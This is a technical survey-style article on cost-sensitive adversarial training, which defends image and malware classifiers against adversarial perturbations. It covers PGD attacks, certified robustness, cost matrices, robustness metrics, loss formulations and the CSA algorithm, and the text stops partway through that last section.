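# Cost-sensitive adversarial training: defending chosen pairs of classes against attack

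## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and pairs of classes

Cost-sensitive adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool, especially where a mistake would do the most harm. A classifier sorts inputs such as photographs, medical scans or program files into a fixed set of classes. Since 2013 researchers have known that an attacker can make a neural network misclassify an input by altering it very slightly. The standard remedy, adversarial training, trains the network on inputs altered in this way and treats every wrong answer as equally bad. The cost-sensitive version concentrates on chosen pairs of classes, to keep the network from mistaking an input of one class for a member of the other.

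### From scores to a predicted class

For each input $x$, a network with $m$ classes computes $m$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

Practitioners treat these numbers as probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is cat.

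Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. The loss here is about 0.4 if the photograph shows a cat and about 2.4 if it shows a truck. It depends only on the true class's probability, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong classes.

### Small changes, large effects

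An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the network misclassifies it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced adversarial images for deep networks by searching for the barely perceptible change that most increased the network's error.

Researchers were at first puzzled that such small changes were enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to many small effects adding up across a high-dimensional input. Consider a linear score, the sum of each pixel value times a weight. An attacker who may shift every pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ can raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. With $n$ pixel values, the score rises by $\epsilon n$ times the average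 absolute weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each value shifts by 8/255, the score rises by almost 1, though no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its positive and negative effects largely cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

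The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, limits how much the attacker can change the image, usually as measured by the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half the full range, or many values by a little each.

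The same numerical budget therefore gives an attacker very different power in the two norms. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm captures human perception exactly. Researchers use them because they are precise and because earlier work used them.

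### How an attacker searches

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any class other than the input's true class, called the seed class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network predicts a class the attacker picked in advance, called the target class. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. The shortcut takes less computation but is often less accurate. It also doesn't measure how easily an attacker can cause one particular confusion, because it moves the input toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

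The workhorse for both kinds is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the untargeted form, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value makes the loss larger.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
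4. Wherever a value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $y$ for the true class, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the target class and moves the prediction towards it. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single full-sized step.

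PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss, but it could in principle stop at a local maximum well below the highest one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist that PGD doesn't find.

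### Training against the search

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem with two nested halves:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation holds the network fixed and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss on this input the most. PGD solves this problem approximately. The outer minimisation holds the perturbed inputs fixed and updates the parameters so that the network classifies them correctly. The two steps alternate on every small batch of training data, so the attack is always against the current network. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

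How well adversarial training works depends on how its inner half alters the inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of inputs altered by their one-step attack. Training on such inputs reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on inputs with random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

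With ordinary training, their network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training against seven-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lowered this clean accuracy to 87.3%, and the network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack. Defences have improved considerably since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 98 defended models published between 2018 and 2024, all tested at the same budget with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, while the averages were 87.49% and 53.44%.

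### Tested robustness and proved robustness

All those figures under attack are empirical, because they count the images on which every attack tried so far has failed. The 2017 network kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD, but the same network kept only 45.8% against twenty. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of a first one, had cut the success of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

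Adversarial training has lasted better than distillation, but it offers no guarantee either. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training reduces a loss that may be lower than the true worst-case loss.

Certified robustness is a guarantee that no perturbation within the budget, by any method known or unknown, changes the prediction. One way to get it is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. Suppose that when the input moves by some $\ell_2$ distance, the whole vector of scores moves by at most $L$ times that distance. The prediction is then safe within a radius of

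$$\frac{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{second}}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

where the numerator is the gap between the two highest scores. With $L = 1$ and a gap of 0.6, the certified radius is about 0.42. The proof covers the stability of the prediction and not its truth: a network can be wrong and certifiably stay wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the network both classifies correctly and can prove safe. For the same network, test inputs, norm and budget, this gives

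$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical accuracy}$$

A wide gap between the outer two may mean a weak proof or a weak attack, and the numbers alone do not tell which.

Certified accuracies are usually reported for smaller budgets. The largest CIFAR-10 network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at $\ell_2$ radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The 55.8% is not comparable with the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained model, because the largest of these radii is about 0.42 and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker of the previous section can move an image four times as far in $\ell_2$ distance.

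### Ninety numbers behind one

Overall robust accuracy, empirical or certified, is a single share computed over all test inputs. An adversarial confusion matrix breaks the results down by true and predicted class. Each row stands for a true class and each column for the class that the network predicts under attack. The diagonal entry of a row is the share of that class that the network classifies correctly under attack, and every other entry is the share that it misclassifies as that column's class.

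Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, give such matrices for six datasets. Under PGD, their standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had an overall robust accuracy of 52.1%, with 71.6% on the diagonal for automobiles and 25.3% for cats. The other 74.7% of cat images were misclassified, a large share of them as dogs.

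With ten classes, there are ten diagonal cells and 10 × 9 = 90 others. Each of the 90 represents a class pair, which is an ordered pair of true class and predicted class. Mistaking a cat for a dog and mistaking a dog for a cat are therefore separate entries, and their values can differ.

The meaning of an off-diagonal entry depends on the attack used. Suppose an attacker could get 60 of 100 cat images classified as dogs, and could get 40 of those 60 classified as frogs instead. If an untargeted attack always reaches dog first, the table shows 60 under dog and 0 under frog, so cat-to-frog wrongly looks safe. If targeted attacks are run separately against each wrong class, the table shows 60 and 40. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) uses both kinds of table. In its targeted table, each entry is the success rate of attacks from the row's class to the column's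 class, and a row's entries need not add up to 100%. Checking whether one specific confusion is possible requires a targeted table or a certified counterpart.

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) computed certified error rates for individual pairs of classes on an MNIST network trained to resist all confusions equally, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. The overall robust error, the share of test digits without a guarantee against every wrong class, was 13.80%. For individual pairs, the share without a guarantee ranged from 0.26% for 1 taken for 9 to about 10% for 9 taken for 4.

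### Malware and harmless programs

Which class pairs are weak matters little in digit recognition, but it matters in security. A malware detector has two classes and so two class pairs: malware classified as harmless, and a harmless program classified as malware. An attacker who makes small edits to a malicious file, keeps it working and gets it past the detector has, in Carlini and Wagner's words, "entirely defeated the malware classifier". An attacker who makes the detector flag a harmless program has caused a false alarm, which can be a nuisance and is occasionally expensive, but few attackers stand to gain from it.

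A uniform defence, which trains against all misclassifications equally, cannot account for this difference. In the min-max objective, the label $y$ only determines which class should have a high probability. A malicious file to which the network gives a 10% probability of being malicious adds the same loss as a harmless file with a 10% probability of being harmless. For example, two detectors might each be tested under attack on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files. If the first lets 200 malicious files through and raises 50 false alarms, while the second lets 50 through and raises 200, both have the same overall robust accuracy of 87.5%.

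The indifference matters because networks can't resist every attack. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted one class for every input. Larger networks do much better, though even the best model in Bunzel's comparison fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Evans argue that uniform training uses a large part of a network's limited capacity on confusions that hardly matter. They propose listing the harm of confusing each pair of classes in a table, the cost matrix, and training for robustness where the entries are large. For the malware detector, training would then favor the second model over the first.

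## The cost matrix and what robustness for a class pair means

The cost matrix is older than adversarial examples. It comes from work on classifiers that must act on uncertain evidence, such as a bank's system for approving card payments. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule for such classifiers. Let $C(j,k)$ be the harm done when the classifier predicts class $k$ for an input of true class $j$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that the true class is $j$. (Elkan's own tables put the predicted class first.) Predicting $k$ then has the expected cost

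$$\sum_j p_j\, C(j,k)$$

and the best prediction is the class with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable class. It can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With two classes and no charge for correct answers, the rule comes down to a threshold. A tumour classifier should predict "malignant" whenever the probability of malignancy exceeds

$$\frac{C(\text{benign},\text{malignant})}{C(\text{benign},\text{malignant})+C(\text{malignant},\text{benign})}$$

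If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

This works only while the probabilities are accurate, and an attacker tries to distort them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own costs. In one version the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message. A standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer's changes and all 481 after them, while a filter that anticipated the spammer's best strategy missed 93. Asif, Xing and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification*, trained linear classifiers for a given cost matrix. The adversary in their method is more of a mathematical device. Minimising the cost-weighted errors directly is generally intractable, and they avoid this by treating properties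 of the training data as uncertain. Zhang and Evans then applied the cost matrix to neural networks and to attackers who perturb the input.

### Shapes of the matrix

With $m$ classes the cost matrix has $m$ rows for the true classes and $m$ columns for the predicted ones, with zeros on the diagonal. The costly targets of class $j$ are the classes for which its row has a positive entry:

$$\Omega_j = \{k : C(j,k) > 0\}$$

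A costly seed class is a class with at least one costly target. Zhang and Evans tested four kinds of cost matrix on data with ten classes, which form 90 class pairs.

| Shape | Costly pairs out of 90 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 1 | 4 taken for 9 |
| Single seed class (a row) | 9 | 8 taken for any other digit |
| Single target class (a column) | 9 | any other digit taken for 8 |
| Many pairs | 24 in this example | an animal taken for a vehicle |

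Costs along a row are useful for a class of input that the system must never miss, such as stop signs, and costs down a column are useful for a label that an attacker would want, such as an authorised user's identity in face recognition.

Binary costs, all 0 or 1, only mark which confusions matter, while graded costs also rank them. Zhang and Evans considered a forger who alters the amount on a cheque. They set the cost of mistaking a digit $j$ for a larger digit $k$ at $(k-j)^2$, so turning a 1 into a 9 costs 64 and turning it into a 2 costs 1. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of skin lesions and assigns ten times the cost to mistaking a malignant lesion for a benign one as to the reverse.

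### The defender's harm and the attacker's gain

A classifier's own losses can be the wrong costs to put in the matrix. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer gains 20 from each spam message that gets through and nothing from any other outcome. The filter loses only 1 when spam gets through, but it loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, when it blocks a legitimate message. The spammer has no reason to cause this worse mistake, and in this model cannot cause it, because spammers edit only their own mail. Training for robustness with the filter's losses as the cost matrix would therefore devote nearly all of the robustness to legitimate mail, which nobody is attacking.

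Zhang and Evans define an entry as the potential harm to whoever deploys the model, while Xin and colleagues read a zero to mean that attackers have no significant incentive. The two readings differ in the spam case. For adversarial training, it seems best to combine them by entering the harm to the defender only where somebody stands to gain from causing it. The costs of errors that no attacker caused then belong in a separate matrix. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, avoid the problem by treating the contest as zero-sum, so that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, but this assumption fits a saboteur better than a spammer.

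### Measures of robustness for costly pairs

Let $D$ be the test inputs that belong to costly seed classes, and let $R(x)$ be the set of classes that an attacker may be able to make the network predict for $x$ within the perturbation budget. In an empirical test, $R(x)$ holds the classes that targeted attacks reached. In a certified one it holds every class that a proof has failed to rule out. The expression $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not. The two measures of Zhang and Evans are then

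$$\text{cost-sensitive robust error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}\{R(x)\cap\Omega_y \neq \varnothing\}$$

$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{k\in\Omega_y} C(y,k)\,\mathbf{1}\{k\in R(x)\}$$

The robust error is the share of costly inputs with at least one costly target open to the attacker, whatever that target costs. The robust cost adds up the costs of all the open targets. (The formula that Zhang and Evans print for the error counts safe inputs from every class but divides by the costly ones alone. It makes sense only if both counts run over $D$.)

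Cost-sensitive robust errors computed with different cost matrices are not comparable, even for the same network. On Zhang and Evans's uniformly trained MNIST network, the error is 22.28% when the digit 8 is the only seed class and 5.24% when it is the only target class. The first figure is higher because an image of an 8 counts as an error if robustness fails for any of the nine other digits, while an image of another digit can fail only for the target 8, and many digits look nothing like an 8.

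Cost-sensitive learning without attackers has an older measure, the average cost of the network's mistakes on unaltered inputs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(y_i,\hat{y}_i)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class. A low value is no evidence of robustness. Zhang and Evans compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained to reduce this cost, using the forger's matrix with a further charge of 0.1 for a digit taken for a smaller one. The average cost of mistakes fell from 0.054 to 0.016. The robust cost of both networks was 85.197, which is also what one gets by adding up the full row of the matrix for every test digit. In other words, the certification method could rule out practically no costly confusion on any image, with or without the cost-sensitive training.

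Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari (2019), in *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications*, multiply the costs by the adversarial confusion matrix $M$ instead:

$$S = \sum_{j,k} C(j,k)\,M(j,k)$$

Each attacked input ends up in one class and adds to only one cell of $M$, though the attack determines which cell. $S$ therefore includes the cost of only one mistake per input.

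### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier sorts files into ransomware, adware and legitimate programs, with the following invented costs.

| True class | Predicted ransomware | Predicted adware | Predicted legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Adware | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test set has 100 files of each class. Without an attack, the network labels four ransomware files as adware and two as legitimate, and it labels five adware files as legitimate. Its other mistakes have zero cost in the matrix. Targeted attacks show that an attacker can pass off 15 ransomware files as adware only, five as legitimate only and 20 as either, which leaves 60 safe. The attacker can also pass off 30 adware files as legitimate. These counts include the files that the network mislabels without an attack.

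| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of mistakes without attack | (4×4 + 2×10 + 5×1) / 300 | 0.14 |
| Cost-sensitive robust error | (40 + 30) / 200 | 35% |
| Robust cost | (35×4 + 25×10 + 30×1) / 200 | 2.1 |
| $S$, if the attack picks the costliest open class | 0.15×4 + 0.25×10 + 0.30×1 | 3.4 |
| $S$, if the attack mostly picks the nearest class | 0.30×4 + 0.10×10 + 0.30×1 | 2.5 |

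In the last row, the attack turns 15 of the 20 doubly exposed files into adware, because adware is closer. The network is no safer than in the row above, though its score is better. Terzi and colleagues compute their score with an attack that takes the costs into account, which is sounder.

### A perfect score for a useless network

A network that labels every file as ransomware would get a perfect score of zero on every line of that table, even though it would be wrong about two thirds of the files. No attack can change its predictions, and the cost matrix assigns zero cost to predicting ransomware.

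The matrix violates one of the "reasonableness" conditions in Elkan's paper, which requires a wrong label always to cost more than the right one. Here half of the entries for wrong labels are zero. A network that gives every input the same label scores perfectly if that label's column contains only zeros. Every matrix with a single costly pair, row or column has such a column, so a useless network can score perfectly under three of the four shapes.

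Milder forms appear in real experiments. Hartnett and colleagues chose 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, as sensitive. They assigned a cost of 200 to missing a sensitive class and 5 to a false alarm. When the network predicted the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one, the average cost on unaltered photographs fell from 6.47 to 2.38, but accuracy fell from 68.3% to 61.2%. They note that if the cost of a miss grows without limit, the classifier will always predict a sensitive class. Terzi and colleagues report a more extreme result on a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Raising the training costs to the tenth power instead of the first improved one network's score from −6.33 to −55.17, measured relative to an ordinary adversarially trained network, with lower being better, but its error under attack rose from 70.23% to 92.62%.

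Clean accuracy therefore has to be reported with any cost-sensitive measure. When choosing models, Zhang and Evans considered only networks with a classification error below 4% on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10.

Overall clean accuracy can miss failures on individual classes, though. With 1,000 equally common classes, a network that never predicted the costly target class would have perfect robustness for that class's column of the cost matrix, and its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Uneven class sizes can also hide failures. On the skin lesion images used by Xin and colleagues, most of which are benign, one uniformly trained network had 83.1% accuracy but recognised only 0.8% of the malignant lesions. Clean accuracy on each costly seed class and each costly target class would reveal both failures.

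### Adding up targets that an attacker cannot combine

An attack on one input produces one prediction. Robust cost nevertheless charges a ransomware file that can pass as adware or as legitimate with 4 + 10 = 14, though the worst that can happen is 10. The alternative is to charge each input only for its costliest open target:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\max_{k\in\Omega_y} \,C(y,k)\,\mathbf{1}\{k\in R(x)\}$$

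In the worked example this gives 1.7 instead of 2.1. With binary costs it equals the cost-sensitive robust error.

Whether costs are combined by sum or by maximum can change which image ranks as safer. Suppose that, under the forger's matrix, an attacker can turn one image of a 0 into any digit from 1 to 8, and another only into a 9. The sum is 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 64 = 204 for the first image and 81 for the second, while the maximum is 64 for the first and 81 for the second. A forger who wants the largest possible amount would choose the second image, even though it is much safer by the sum. The two measures also differ widely for whole networks. If an attacker could turn every MNIST test digit into any other digit, the sum would give the 85.2 reported above, and the maximum about 29.2.

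The sum is useful when different attackers want different targets, because it falls when one target is blocked even if a worse one stays open, while the maximum stays the same. It also suits a defender who doesn't know which target an attacker will try, since dividing it by the number of costly targets gives the expected harm of a target picked at random. For a single attacker who knows the costs, the maximum is the right figure. A study with graded costs could easily report both.

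### Inputs that the network already gets wrong

Suppose the cost matrix assigns a cost only to classifying a 4 as a 9, and the network classifies a certain 4 as a 6. This mistake has zero cost, but definitions differ on whether the image counts as safe.

Zhang and Evans call an image of a 4 safe from 9 if a certified bound shows that the score for 4 stays at least as high as the score for 9 under every allowed perturbation. The score for 6 doesn't matter. Suppose the logits for 4, 6 and 9 are 2, 5 and 1, and the bound shows that no allowed perturbation can raise 9 above 4. The image then counts as safe, which agrees with the cost matrix because no attacker can obtain a 9. But if the logits are 1, 5 and 2, the image fails, even if 6 stays far above 9 under every allowed perturbation and so no attacker can obtain a 9.

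Xin and colleagues use a certified radius, the distance within which no perturbation can cause the costly confusion. They set it to zero for every input that the network misclassifies, so both images fail. They also add the costs of all of a misclassified input's costly targets to the robust cost. Their CIFAR-10 networks have a clean accuracy of only about 65%, so ordinary errors can make up a good part of the robust cost.

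The advantage of the stricter rule is that a network that classifies every input as a 6 no longer gets a perfect score for the pair. But when only one seed class is costly, a network that always predicts that class still gets a perfect score, because it classifies every costly input correctly and no attack can change its prediction.

The results of Xin and colleagues for a single pair are hard to reconcile with either convention. At a cost of 1, their definitions make the robust cost equal to 1 minus the certified share of costly inputs. But one network with a certified share of 50.4% has a robust cost of 0.18 instead of 0.496, and another with a certified share of 80.4% has a robust cost of 0.31 instead of 0.196. A more lenient rule for misclassified inputs could explain the low value but not the high one. Until someone explains the discrepancy, their certified shares are probably the better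 guide for single pairs.

A third definition would fit the cost matrix best. It would count an input as safe if no allowed perturbation leads to a costly prediction, whatever the network predicts instead. The clean accuracy of the seed class would measure ordinary errors separately.

### Where the costs come from

Researchers mostly make up the values in the cost matrix. Zhang and Evans say that their image sets suggest no obvious costs. Hartnett and colleagues call their values mostly arbitrary and ask whether a missed tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan's formula converts those ratios into probability thresholds for predicting "malignant" of about 9%, 1% and 0.1%.

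Terzi and colleagues base their CIFAR-10 costs on distances between words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, so confusing a cat with a truck has a higher cost than confusing it with a dog. These distances are easy to obtain but reflect harm poorly. They are the same in both directions, so mistaking malware for a legitimate program gets the same cost as the reverse. The most harmful confusions are also often between things that look alike, such as malignant and benign moles, which any measure of resemblance would place close together.

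A cost matrix can have too many entries to set individually. A thousand classes have 999,000 class pairs, so Hartnett and colleagues sorted the classes into two groups and set only four numbers. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for extracting decision rules, notes that tuning every entry becomes computationally intractable as the number of classes grows. Its default costs come from the ratios of the class sizes, which gives mistakes on rare classes high costs whether or not those mistakes do any harm.

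Even a two-by-two cost matrix can contain errors, as Elkan showed with one published alongside a German dataset of loan applicants. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is. The matrix should therefore record the profit of 1 as a gain when the bank lends to a good customer, but instead it records the lost profit as a cost when the bank refuses one. This error doesn't change which decision is cheaper for a given applicant, but it distorts the totals. In Elkan's example, two sets of four customers differ by 8 in the bank's accounts but by 6 according to the matrix. Robust cost is also a total, so it is open to the same kind of error.

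Recent work tries to infer the costs from people's judgements. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) describes a method in which a person sees the confusion matrices of two classifiers and chooses the one they prefer. The method infers the weights from many such choices. People may well find this easier than assigning a number to each mistake.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give every example its own cost. If several people have judged whether a comment is toxic, the cost of misclassifying it is the size of

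$$\log\frac{\text{yes votes}+1}{\text{no votes}+1}$$

A ten-to-nothing vote gives a cost of about 2.4 and a six-to-four vote about 0.34, so a mistake on the clear case counts seven times as much. One of their models misclassified 5.3% of comments but incurred only 1.8% of the possible cost, because most of its errors fell on borderline cases. Training with these costs helped inconsistently or not at all. The votes measure how clear a case is and give little information about the consequences of a mistake. Neither method was designed for attacks, where an attacker can exploit one weakness repeatedly.

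Setting a cost too high in the matrix wastes some robustness on a pair that didn't need it. Wrongly setting a cost to zero is worse, because the pair gets no protection and its failures are left out of every measure in this section. Hartnett and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker learns the matrix, and such an attacker could target the unprotected pairs.

A tester who has recorded which classes are open for every input, including those to which the matrix assigns zero cost, can recompute the measures for other costs without running another attack. For example, if the true cost of mistaking ransomware for adware is 10 instead of 4, the robust cost in the worked example rises from 2.1 to 3.15. The network would still need retraining for the new costs.

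## Putting costs into the training loss

The simplest way to bring a cost matrix into adversarial training is to change the loss and leave the attack unchanged. PGD perturbs the training images exactly as in uniform training, and the costs affect only the loss computed on the perturbed images. This takes a few lines of code and almost no extra computation.

### Weights for whole classes

A class-weighted loss multiplies the loss of each example by a factor $w_y$ set by its true class:

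$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[w_y \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes this as the common form of several methods, most of which derive the weights from the network's errors during training. A defender can also set them by hand, for instance 5 for malware and 1 for harmless files. For a given network, the weight doesn't affect the attack, because multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't move its maximum.

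The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits determines how training changes the scores. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k} = p_i\left(\mathbf{1}\{i=k\} - p_k\right)$$

so for the weighted cross-entropy

$$\frac{\partial\left(-w_y \log p_y\right)}{\partial z_k} = w_y\left(p_k - \mathbf{1}\{k=y\}\right)$$

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the true class's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the network gives an attacked ransomware file probabilities of 0.2 for ransomware, 0.3 for adware and 0.5 for legitimate. The unweighted gradient is (−0.8, 0.3, 0.5), and weighting the loss by 5 changes it to (−4, 1.5, 2.5). The gradient for "legitimate" is still five thirds of the gradient for "adware", however much worse one mistake is than the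 other.

Class weights are enough for a two-class malware detector, since each true class has only one wrong answer. They also work for a row of the cost matrix whose errors all have the same cost. But they cannot single out one pair of classes, or protect a column without adding weight to every other confusion of the same seed classes.

Class weights have had mixed results. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), weighting the adversarial training loss raised robust accuracy on the most vulnerable class by about 7 points, while overall clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that an earlier reweighting scheme did not even out robustness between classes, and that a loss that also accounted for which classes the examples were mistaken for did better.

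### Adding the expected cost

Galdran, Dolz and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images*, graded an eye disease on a five-step scale, where a mistake of four steps is much worse than a mistake of one. Cross-entropy treats all wrong grades alike, so they added the expected cost of the prediction to the loss:

$$-\log p_y + \lambda \sum_k C(y,k)\,p_k$$

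The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the costs count. Galdran and colleagues had no attacker in mind, but the same loss works on perturbed images. Write $\bar{C} = \sum_j C(y,j)\,p_j$ for the average cost under the current probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\sum_i C(y,i)\,p_i = \sum_i C(y,i)\,p_i\left(\mathbf{1}\{i=k\}-p_k\right) = p_k\left(C(y,k)-\bar{C}\right)$$

Training on this term lowers the logits of classes whose cost is above the average and raises the logits of classes whose cost is below it. For the ransomware file, with the costs of 4 and 10 from the earlier example, the average is 6.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the gradients are as follows.

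| Class | Probability | Cost | Cross-entropy gradient | Expected-cost gradient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0.2 | 0 | −0.80 | −1.24 | −2.04 |
| Adware | 0.3 | 4 | 0.30 | −0.66 | −0.36 |
| Legitimate | 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 2.40 |

Although adware is the wrong class, the combined loss raises its score because adware is a less serious mistake than "legitimate". A class weight cannot raise the score of a wrong class.

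The cost term has little effect when $p_k$ is small. If the attack has pushed the file towards adware and left "legitimate" with a probability of 0.001, the cost of 10 hardly affects the gradient. An attacker who aimed for "legitimate" might still reach it, but an attack that ignores the costs does little to train the network against that.

The cost term's gradient also becomes small when the attack succeeds completely. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, the average cost is 9.984 and the gradient for "legitimate" is 0.016, compared with 0.998 for cross-entropy. This may be partly why Galdran and colleagues could not train on the expected cost alone. Their network got stuck putting every image into one of two grades, which they attributed to the scarcity of the other grades. Adding the cost term to cross-entropy improved a standard measure of agreement with the doctors' grades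 from 75.8 to 77.3.

### The CSA algorithm

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, combined this loss with adversarial training to protect one chosen class. Their example is a machine that recognises banknotes, where a forger would go for the large denominations. For a protected class $s$, their cost-sensitive adversarial model (CSA) uses the matrix

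$$C(j,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & j=k \\ c & j \ne k \text{ and } (j=s \text{ or } k=s) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both the row and the column of the protected class therefore have the cost $c$, which is 10 in the MNIST experiments. Each round of the published algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of clean training images.
2. Generate an adversarial example from each.
3. Update the network on the clean images, using cross-entropy plus expected cost.
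4. Update it on the adversarial examples, using the same loss.

The paper's min-max formula puts the expected cost inside the inner maximisation, but its worked version computes the attack from the ordinary loss alone. The MNIST experiments also depart from the alternating scheme, because the model trains on clean images for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then on images attacked with PGD for another ten.

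For images of the protected class, the method turns out to be a class weight in disguise. Every wrong answer costs $c$, so the added term is $c(1-p_s)$, and the gradient of the whole loss is

$$(1 + c\,p_s)\left(p_k - \mathbf{1}\{k=s\}\right)$$

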